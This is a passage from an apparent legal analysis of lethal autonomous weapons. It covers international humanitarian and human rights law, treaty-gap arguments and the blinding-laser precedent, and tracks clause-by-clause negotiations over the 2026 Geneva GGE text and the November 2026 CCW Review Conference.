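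The argument from custom is weak, because armies have used landmines for generations and a mine explodes without anyone deciding whom it should kill. The argument from compassion is stronger. An artillery shell can't feel compassion either, but a gunner who sees children near the target can decide not to fire, while someone who activated an autonomous weapon an hour earlier may never see them.

Both that argument and the public's objections concern machines killing people, rather than machines being hard to understand. A predictable robot that hunted soldiers by a simple, published rule would probably disturb most people more than an opaque gun that shoots down missiles when no aircraft are nearby. The clause therefore supports a ban on weapons that target people more than a ban on opaque ones.

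The tribunal's approach could still help decide some cases. If a judge considered humanity when choosing between Schmitt's and the ICRC's readings of the rule against indiscriminate weapons, they would probably choose the ICRC's, because it protects more civilians. The tank-hunting drone might then be unlawful for an army that expects to fight on farmland. The approach is harder to apply to a weapon that replaces its own task, because there is no existing rule about changing tasks for the judge to interpret.

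### The right to life

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, forbids arbitrary killing. The court held in 1996 that this protection of the right to life continues to apply in war, but that IHL determines which wartime killings are arbitrary. A right-to-life argument about a wartime killing therefore depends on the IHL rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions.

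The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the covenant, broadly agreed in its General Comment 36 of 2018. It wrote that lethal force consistent with IHL and other applicable law is "in general, not arbitrary", while indiscriminate attacks and failures to take precautions violate the right to life. It also said that states should not develop and operate autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" unless "it has been established" that their use conforms with the right to life and other international law.

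The committee did not call autonomous weapons illegal. In the next paragraph, it found the threat or use of nuclear weapons "incompatible with respect for the right to life", so it was willing to condemn a weapon outright when it thought the law supported this. In *To Use AI or Not to Use AI*, Shany (2024), who served on the committee until 2020, reads the passage on autonomous weapons as a call for extra caution. He thinks later versions could satisfy human rights law, given good enough evidence and safeguards.

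The passage still matters because it reverses the court's starting point. Under the 1996 opinion, a weapon is lawful unless someone identifies a rule against it. The committee wants a state to establish a weapon's legality before using it, which might be difficult for an opaque drone if its makers cannot say when it will fail. But the committee's comments are influential rather than binding, and the state would normally establish legality through its own legal review, so a government that considers a weapon lawful if it works in the desert could approve the drone on that basis.

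Human rights law also considers dignity, which IHL mostly doesn't use as a separate test for weapons. The committee says the right to life includes a life with dignity. Shany suggests that this could support a claim that letting machines decide whom to kill is incompatible with the right. According to this argument, the machine treats a person as a source of data about risk, and killing someone on that basis is degrading even if the target is lawful.

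Many people find that objection persuasive, but armies already kill people in similar ways. Shany mentions American drone strikes on unnamed men whose patterns of behaviour resembled those of militants. The comparison could mean that autonomous weapons are not uniquely degrading, or that some existing strikes are degrading too. Either way, the objection has little to do with whether the software is opaque. It would apply even if an engineer could explain every step by which a machine classified a man as a threat, because the machine would still have decided from data that he should die.

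Human rights law is more closely connected to explainability through its rules on accountability. The committee requires states to investigate suspected violations of the right to life in war, and says they should generally disclose how they identify targets. If the tank-hunting drone destroys a harvester and kills its driver, investigators will want to know why. They can examine the training images, the test results and the commander's orders even if nobody can explain the output that led to the strike. The duty to investigate is therefore a good reason to require records, but not clearly a reason to ban the drone.

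The human rights argument is much stronger outside armed conflict. A border guard may normally use lethal force only as a last resort to protect life. Human Rights Watch points out that an autonomous weapon could not talk to a person to defuse a situation. An automatic gun that shot anyone who crossed a fence would very probably violate the right to life, however well its owners understood how it worked.

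Some important states would dispute the whole approach in wars abroad. The United States and Israel have long denied that the covenant binds them outside their own territory, and China has signed it but never ratified it.

### Whether asking for a treaty admits a gap

Most governments that call these weapons unacceptable seem to be describing what the law should become. According to Human Rights Watch, Austria asked at the GGE in 2021 for binding rules on what the international community "would consider unacceptable". Ecuador complained that it was unclear how IHL applies, the Philippines called existing norms "ill-equipped", and Algeria said current law was not sufficient. China wrote in 2016 of filling a "legal gap". The seven European states were unusual because they claimed that the worst weapons were already illegal and also asked other states to outlaw them.

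Shany noted that in 2021 the ICRC recommended new binding rules and did not claim that existing law strictly bans lethal autonomous weapons as a class. In its 2026 position paper, the ICRC claims that existing law strictly bans the opaque ones, but it does not claim this about the others.

A government that considers existing law sufficient can cite these requests for a ban as evidence that no ban exists yet. The nuclear powers and their allies made a similar argument in 1996, and the court partly accepted it. It treated the Assembly's yearly requests for a convention against nuclear weapons as evidence that states wanted to take a further step. The International Law Commission also warns that states sometimes write a rule into treaties because no customary rule exists.

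But states also write down rules that already bind them. The General Assembly declared genocide a crime under international law in 1946. In Article I of the 1948 Genocide Convention, the parties "confirm" that it is one. Nobody concludes that genocide was lawful before the convention came into force. Even when a rule already binds them, states may want a treaty to settle a disputed interpretation, add penalties or extend a ban on use to production.

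A request for a treaty therefore proves little by itself, and the government's reasons for it matter more. Saying that a treaty would confirm an existing prohibition supports the claim that the weapon is already illegal, while saying that existing law is insufficient undermines it. The commission counts statements made during drafting as evidence, so a delegation that stresses the gap to win support for negotiations may weaken its own legal case if the negotiations fail. Human Rights Watch runs some of this risk when it argues that a treaty would fill a gap in "international treaty law", although customary law may still cover what treaties do not.

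### The ban on blinding lasers

In October 1995 the CCW's parties avoided much of this difficulty by adopting a protocol on permanently blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them in war. The protocol had practical importance because a Chinese company was already offering a portable laser of this kind for sale.

States disagreed about whether existing law forbade these lasers. Some thought that permanent blindness was unnecessary suffering, while others replied that a soldier who may lawfully be killed may also be blinded. The protocol gave the states that joined it a clear rule, so they did not need to settle the argument. The ICRC's study of customary law now lists the ban as binding on every state.

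The precedent is encouraging for anyone who wants to ban an autonomous weapon before armies depend on it, but blinding lasers were easier to define. The protocol covers weapons "specifically designed" to blind and leaves out accidental blinding by other lasers, such as rangefinders. France's proposed ban could follow this model fairly closely, since engineers can deliberately give a drone the ability to change its mission. A ban on opaque weapons would need a different test, because nobody designs a classifier to be hard to understand.

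## The text agreed in Geneva in September 2026

The GGE took three years to agree on a text about autonomous weapons. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said when he presented the result that the group had held 30 days of formal meetings in those years, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The group adopted its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Express Tribune reported that the next day, before the text was public, the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 countries had agreed.

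The report contains "a set of elements of an instrument", which are provisions that a later treaty, declaration or set of guidelines could use. The elements are not binding. They developed from a rolling text that the chair had been revising since 2024. The GGE on LAWS version of 18 December 2025 recorded what delegations had provisionally accepted, on the understanding that no part was final until the whole text was agreed. Several delegations reopened the text in the final week.

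Paragraph numbers changed from one draft to the next, so the same clause has a different number depending on the day.

| Clause | 18 December 2025 | 2 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | I.1 | 25 | 25 | The system must be capable of killing |
| Effects that people cannot anticipate | III.2 | 32 | 32 | Dispute over "prohibited" |
| Making and transferring unlawful weapons | III.4 | 34 | None | Deleted |
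| Human involvement | III.6 | 36 | 35 | Order of the words reversed |
| Changes to mission parameters | III.7C | 38 | 37 | Threshold became a "material" change |
| Legal reviews | IV.1–2 | 39 | 38 | Each state follows its own obligations |
| Understanding the weapon | IV.4 | 40 | 39 | Four terms added, then one removed |

Delegations did much of the final bargaining in closed meetings. The United Nations publishes transcripts of the open meetings, but speech-recognition software produces them, so even short quotations may be slightly inaccurate. In one transcript, China offers compromises on the "salinity" of autonomous weapons, presumably a transcription error for "lethality".

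### What counts as a lethal autonomous weapon

The December text described a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and technological components that can find, choose and attack a target without a human operator stepping in. In paragraph 25 of the adopted version, the components now need only be "operating together", and the system must be capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". The international lawyer Aurel Sari examined this version in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

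Sari thought the first change could widen the definition considerably. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery is not functionally integrated with it, because the battery can fire without the station, but the two might well be "operating together". In a network of sensors, software and launchers that swap roles during a battle, it may be impossible to say in advance which parts make up the weapon. States that joined Additional Protocol I might then have to carry out legal reviews of equipment that is not a weapon. The chair had told delegations that the new phrase meant the same as the old one and merely avoided terms they understood differently. Sari's reading fits the words better, but a government that prefers the narrower meaning can cite the chair.

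The phrase about loss of life resembles the first item on China's list of unacceptable features, and it excludes fewer systems than it seems to. A United Nations transcript shows that on the last afternoon the chair stated for the record that the test is what a system can do. Its main function and its designers' purpose do not matter, and the group had declined to adopt wording based on them. A drone that its owner sends only against empty vehicles therefore counts if it could kill a driver, though a drone that catches other drones in a net probably does not.

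The chair also explained an exception for weapons that people send against a "specific group of targets". It applies only if the people planning or carrying out the attack determined the group themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. If they specify only a category and the system works out which objects belong to it, the weapon still falls under the definition.

The tank-hunting drone described earlier is thus a lethal autonomous weapon when a commander sends it to find any tanks in a square. It apparently is not one when an officer has watched twelve tanks drive down a road and sends it after those twelve. The distinction makes sense, because the officer knows what the drone should hit. But if a farmer's harvester has pulled in behind the tanks by the time the drone arrives, its classifier will be just as unreliable as in the first case.

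### Control and human judgement

The December text stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. Before the final session, the chair proposed "control and human judgement" instead. Delegations spent much of Tuesday, 1 September, discussing the reversed word order, as the United Nations transcript for that afternoon shows.

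Israel wanted the change because it thought that the older phrase, read as a single concept, suggested that people must keep controlling a weapon while it operates. In Israel's view, people can also exercise judgement through the weapon's design, the limits they set beforehand and the decision to activate it. Britain supported the new order because direct action by a person is only one of the many ways armed forces control their weapons. Japan also supported it.

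Pakistan feared that if the text called only the judgement "human", a reader might conclude that a machine could control itself. It also thought that judgement should come first, since people must work out what the law requires before applying it to a weapon. Norway regarded even the old phrase as a major concession, but was willing to accept the reversal if the surrounding paragraphs kept the substance of human control.

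Ireland proposed wording to supply that substance, and Norway extended it. Under this wording, people could control a weapon directly or indirectly, but they would have to make the legal judgements themselves and "retain the capacity to give effect" to them while the weapon operated. Singapore objected that nobody can do this with an air-defence system that has seconds to react. Norway answered that the wording did not require constant control, only that people be able to apply a judgement to the weapon at the moment the law calls for it. This answer is convincing for a drone that searches for hours, but less helpful for a missile-defence gun, whose users must make nearly all their judgements before they switch it on.

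By Thursday the chair had added the words "as feasible" to the next paragraph, which listed the circumstances that people should consider. According to the United Nations transcript, Sri Lanka warned that the addition turned a legal duty into "a discretionary operational preference". The chair later described the adopted text as requiring control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the "international law applicable in armed conflict". The United States had suggested similar wording on Tuesday. Israel wanted the text to refer only to IHL, but the chair's phrase is broader because, as Norway pointed out, human rights law may also apply in a war.

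### Effects that nobody can anticipate

The clause closest to a ban on weapons that nobody understands prohibited the use of autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. It was numbered III.2 in December and paragraph 32 in the drafts of the final week.

The rule applies to how a weapon is used, so the same weapon can comply in one place and break the rule in another. Using the tank-hunting drone would comply over an empty desert but probably not over snowy farmland. Using the swarm that retrains itself between sorties would break the rule almost anywhere with civilians, at least until an engineer had frozen its classifier and tested it. Using the ship's gun, which is opaque but well tested, would comply on the high seas.

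On Wednesday morning, according to the United Nations transcript, the United States called the clause unclear. It said it could work with the ideas of anticipating and limiting effects, but would not support "creating a new prohibition" where existing ones already applied. That afternoon Panama said it wanted to keep the clause because it put into practice the existing law on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. Both governments thus thought that existing law dealt with the problem, but they disagreed about whether to write the rule down. Panama has the better argument if states disagree about what existing law requires, and the earlier dispute over indiscriminate weapons suggests that they do.

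The next day Russia asked the group to replace "it is prohibited" with "must not be used", calling this a matter of style. Norway, Switzerland, Cuba, Austria, Panama and Peru defended "prohibited" because a two-tier approach needs visible prohibitions, although Norway conceded that the two versions meant more or less the same. The chair ended the exchange because he feared "41 statements" about it. Russia also wanted to add a passage from the GGE's 2019 report about other risks, such as losing control of a weapon or letting terrorists acquire one. The United States still wanted substantial changes too, so the chair set the clause aside for later.

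Hours before the group adopted its report, Turkey listed paragraphs 31 and 32 among those that used "must". This suggests that the clause survived with the verb Russia wanted. The evidence is not conclusive, because the paragraph numbers had changed overnight. The clause on mission parameters had moved from paragraph 37 to 36, so negotiators had removed or merged an earlier paragraph.

### Weapons that change their own mission

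In December, clause III.7C listed, among several measures for exercising human control, that countries should ensure that a weapon cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". France had once proposed renouncing weapons with this ability altogether, whereas under the clause, states would build and use their weapons in ways that prevented such changes.

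The word "significantly" made the clause more practical than France's definition. A drone that adds trucks to its target list changes its mission significantly, while one that extends its approach by two minutes does not. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair said on Thursday morning that he now used "material" throughout the text because terms such as "substantially" were too ambiguous. Britain had recommended "material" for legal reviews, where lawyers know the standard well. New Zealand had pointed out that reviewers may have to examine a change closely to find out whether it is material, and the same difficulty applies to this clause. A drone cannot get legal advice in flight, so its engineers would have to decide beforehand which changes are material.

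The draft that delegates discussed on Tuesday allowed a modification if a human "executed or authorized" it. Israel proposed to forbid only modifications made "in a way that would violate IHL". It argued that a system may lawfully update itself without human involvement at the time, within constraints that people set earlier.

Israel's wording would have removed most of the clause's value. It would have let the tank-hunting drone attack a bridge instead, as long as that was lawful, so the commander would still have lost the ability to decide what the drone was for. Israel's concern about updates is reasonable, but the original wording already partly met it, since a person can authorise a range of changes before launch. When Turkey discussed the clause on Friday, it still referred to parameters that a human had authorised, so Israel's proposal had probably failed.

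A more serious weakness is that governments did not agree on whether they must follow the measures. The ICRC told the group that all of them were necessary and already a bare minimum. Israel and Canada did not regard them as requirements that apply in every situation, and Israel said that South Korea and the United States shared its view. Norway praised the chair's introductory words because they made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. By Thursday Stop Killer Robots feared that states could read the list as "an optional menu". If they did, a government whose drone rewrites its own target list could say that it had chosen a different measure, such as an off switch.

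Legal reviews could offer a second safeguard. The December text included a provision for states to review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon finds and engages its targets. Each round of retraining for the swarm might then require a new review. Pakistan thought reviews of modifications mattered more for autonomous weapons than for any earlier weapon. Russia wanted to delete the provision as superfluous. The United States proposed a narrower one, for modifications that could make a weapon unlawful in all circumstances or substantially change when armies may lawfully use it. Brazil thought this could be a way forward, but on Thursday the United States still could not accept the chair's version.

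### Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable

The December text called on states to ensure, through testing and training, that autonomous weapons' capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects "are understood", but it did not require the weapons to be predictable or explainable. The four terms returned during 2026, and by Wednesday, 2 September, they were in paragraph 40C. The chair had just removed "adequate" because some delegations found it ambiguous, and he had extended the requirement from a weapon's operation to its effects.

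Pakistan made the most careful case for keeping the terms. The text already called for people to determine, from a weapon's anticipated effects, that using it would be lawful. They can do that only if they can foresee its behaviour (predictability) and it behaves that way consistently (reliability). After an attack, states must investigate and hold individuals accountable. Pakistan argued that they cannot do so unless they can reconstruct what the system did and why, which requires traceability and explainability. The ICRC agreed and called all four "bridging concepts" between the law and the machine. Ireland mainly wanted the words to appear somewhere in the text so that later negotiators could take them up.

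| Position on 2 September | Who took it |
|---|---|
| Keep the terms | Pakistan, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Peru, Spain, Panama, the ICRC, Stop Killer Robots |
| Keep them with "adequately", "sufficiently" or similar | France, Turkey, Australia, Singapore, Japan, Britain |
| Accept predictability and reliability, with doubts about the rest | India, United Arab Emirates |
| Object unless the text defines the terms or ties them to existing law | Russia, United States |

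The governments that wanted a qualifier were thinking of systems that learn. France said that total explainability "may not always be possible or necessary" for weapons that use machine learning. Turkey said that nobody can guarantee absolute predictability for any complex system, including one that people operate. They were right, but "adequately" has the same weakness as the ICRC's "sufficiently", because each government would apply it to its own weapons.

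Russia said it still did not understand what the terms meant or how anyone would apply them, though it offered to work on definitions. The United States objected that IHL contains no "abstract requirement to understand the weapon system". It was willing to use some of the terms if the text connected them to distinction, proportionality and precautions. India could accept "predictable" and "reliable" but did not know what "explainable" and "traceable" would require of engineers.

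Britain saw no distinct legal meaning in "predictable", "explainable" or "traceable". The United Nations transcript for that afternoon shows that it also had a specific concern about "traceable". The word usually refers to reconstructing the data and logic behind an output, and has little to do with tracing an attack to a responsible commander. Because this meaning is so close to explainability, Britain suggested keeping only "explainable".

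The next morning the chair dropped "explainable" from his revised draft but kept "predictable", "reliable" and "traceable". Chile put its concern on record, and Stop Killer Robots said it did not see why the concept had been removed.

A delegate from Nottingham University defined traceability as recording, retaining and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. An army could do all of that with an opaque classifier. If the classifier labelled a harvester as a tank and a drone destroyed it, investigators could recover the camera image, the label and the time of the strike, but they might never learn why the classifier produced that label. They could still establish whether the commander had seen the classifier's test results, which may matter more in court.

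The chair also made a smaller change to the same paragraph, so that states had to ensure only that a weapon's capabilities and effects "can be understood", not that people understood them. The United States had proposed those words, and the chair explained that understanding is difficult to ensure. The new wording does not specify who must be able to understand the weapon, and an engineer with the training data and a month to study it may understand a drone that its commander cannot.

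A speaker for Utrecht University had argued on Wednesday that the rest of the text would still cover the substance of paragraph 40C if the paragraph were dropped. In the speaker's view, the ban on unforeseeable effects already implies predictability, the provisions on testing and bias concern reliability, and explainability is at least partly present wherever the text calls for understanding. Only traceability would need an addition, and the university suggested that states keep operational logs.

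That argument became more important in the following days. The open sessions do not show which of the three remaining terms got through Friday's closed talks. When the chair presented the adopted text a week later, he said its risk-reduction measures rested on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons "can be understood", and he mentioned none of the four terms.

### What the group deleted

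Austria welcomed the agreement but complained of "important paragraphs deleted" and of fundamental changes that a few delegations had introduced at the last minute. On Thursday it had named former paragraph 34 as one of the deletions. That paragraph said countries "shall refrain from" making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody can use in compliance with IHL. The December version let states keep a minimum number of these weapons for training and for developing countermeasures.

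Turkey had asked the group to delete the paragraph. It argued that IHL governs the use of weapons and does not generally forbid states from making or storing them, except under treaties on particular weapons such as chemical weapons or mines. India made a similar point but was willing to work on the wording. France offered a shorter version and said that states would need to discuss the technical details later to avoid hampering research on countermeasures.

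The chair removed the paragraph because some delegations could not accept "shall", which sounded like treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. He added that the paragraph could return in later negotiations. Brazil, Belgium, Germany, Chile and New Zealand regretted the decision, and Germany put on record that it still considered the subject an integral part of any future negotiation.

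Turkey was largely right about the general law. But a state that may build and store a weapon can use it quickly in an emergency, and if it may also export the weapon, it can leave the unlawful use to the recipient. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers bans transfers for this sort of reason. Without paragraph 34, the text relied on legal reviews to keep unlawful weapons out of arsenals, and states outside Additional Protocol I have no treaty duty to conduct such reviews.

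### Turkey's understandings

Turkey had also asked the group to add a clause saying that the elements do not create, alter or expand any state's rights and obligations. The chair resisted because he was already softening verbs for the same reason and did not want to do both ("braces and belt"). In the formal session on Friday, before the adoption, Turkey instead read out the understandings on which it would join the consensus.

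It said that the elements create no new legal obligations and do not prejudge the nature of any future instrument. The word "must" in the text reflects existing duties and applies to each state only as far as that state's own obligations go. Turkey added that in accepting the text it was not acknowledging settled customary law, and it treated the text as a "technical reference".

Turkey also gave its own reading of the safeguard on mission parameters, by then paragraph 36D. In its view, a weapon may still act autonomously, for example to navigate or to protect itself, if it keeps to parameters "previously authorized by a human being". Navigation within those limits is fairly harmless, but self-protection could endanger civilians. Suppose a drone on its way to attack tanks comes under fire from a gun on the roof of an apartment block and fires back. If its commander authorised return fire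 before launch, the drone has stayed within its parameters as Turkey reads them, even though nobody has considered who lives in the building. The duties of proportionality and precaution would still apply to the commander's decision to authorise return fire.

The same reading may permit the drone that adds trucks to its target list after thirty minutes, if a person authorised the rule. Turkey did not say whether that person must be the commander or could be the programmer.

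Turkey also understood that references to control and judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. It added that nothing in the report should make states share source code or training data. Turkey repeated that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument, though many other delegations wanted it to.

No delegation replied before the chair suspended the meeting, though by then delegates may just have wanted to finish. One government's statement will make it harder to argue later that the consensus shows what all states believe the law to be, although it does not change the text for the others.

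### The Review Conference

The GGE recommended that the parties to the CCW endorse the elements, "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Both recommendations went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026.

At the preparatory meeting in September, Austria wanted to negotiate a protocol and warned that "another deliberative mandate" would solve nothing. Russia welcomed the report but wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion, and it still opposed new restrictions.

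The conference was due to end on 20 November but ran into the next day. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reported that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) attributed the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia.

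The parties agreed that the GGE should keep drafting in 2027 and 2028. They left it to the group to recommend whether the result will be legally binding, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The group's earlier mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument, and its new one is to elaborate the instrument itself. That is some progress, because the group now has to turn loose provisions into a finished document. But the group works by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a recommendation to make the document binding, just as each could block a negotiating mandate in November.

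Campaigners could point to much wider support for a treaty. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 supporters. According to Jurist, the 98 include states that are merely open to negotiating such an instrument. Some may also be outside the CCW, which has 128 parties. When Stop Killer Robots counted the states ready to negotiate on the GGE's text in August, a few were not parties to the convention.

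A large majority has little effect in a forum that decides by consensus, but it would be enough to start negotiations elsewhere, as opponents of anti-personnel mines did in the 1990s. Russia, China and the United States never joined the resulting treaty.
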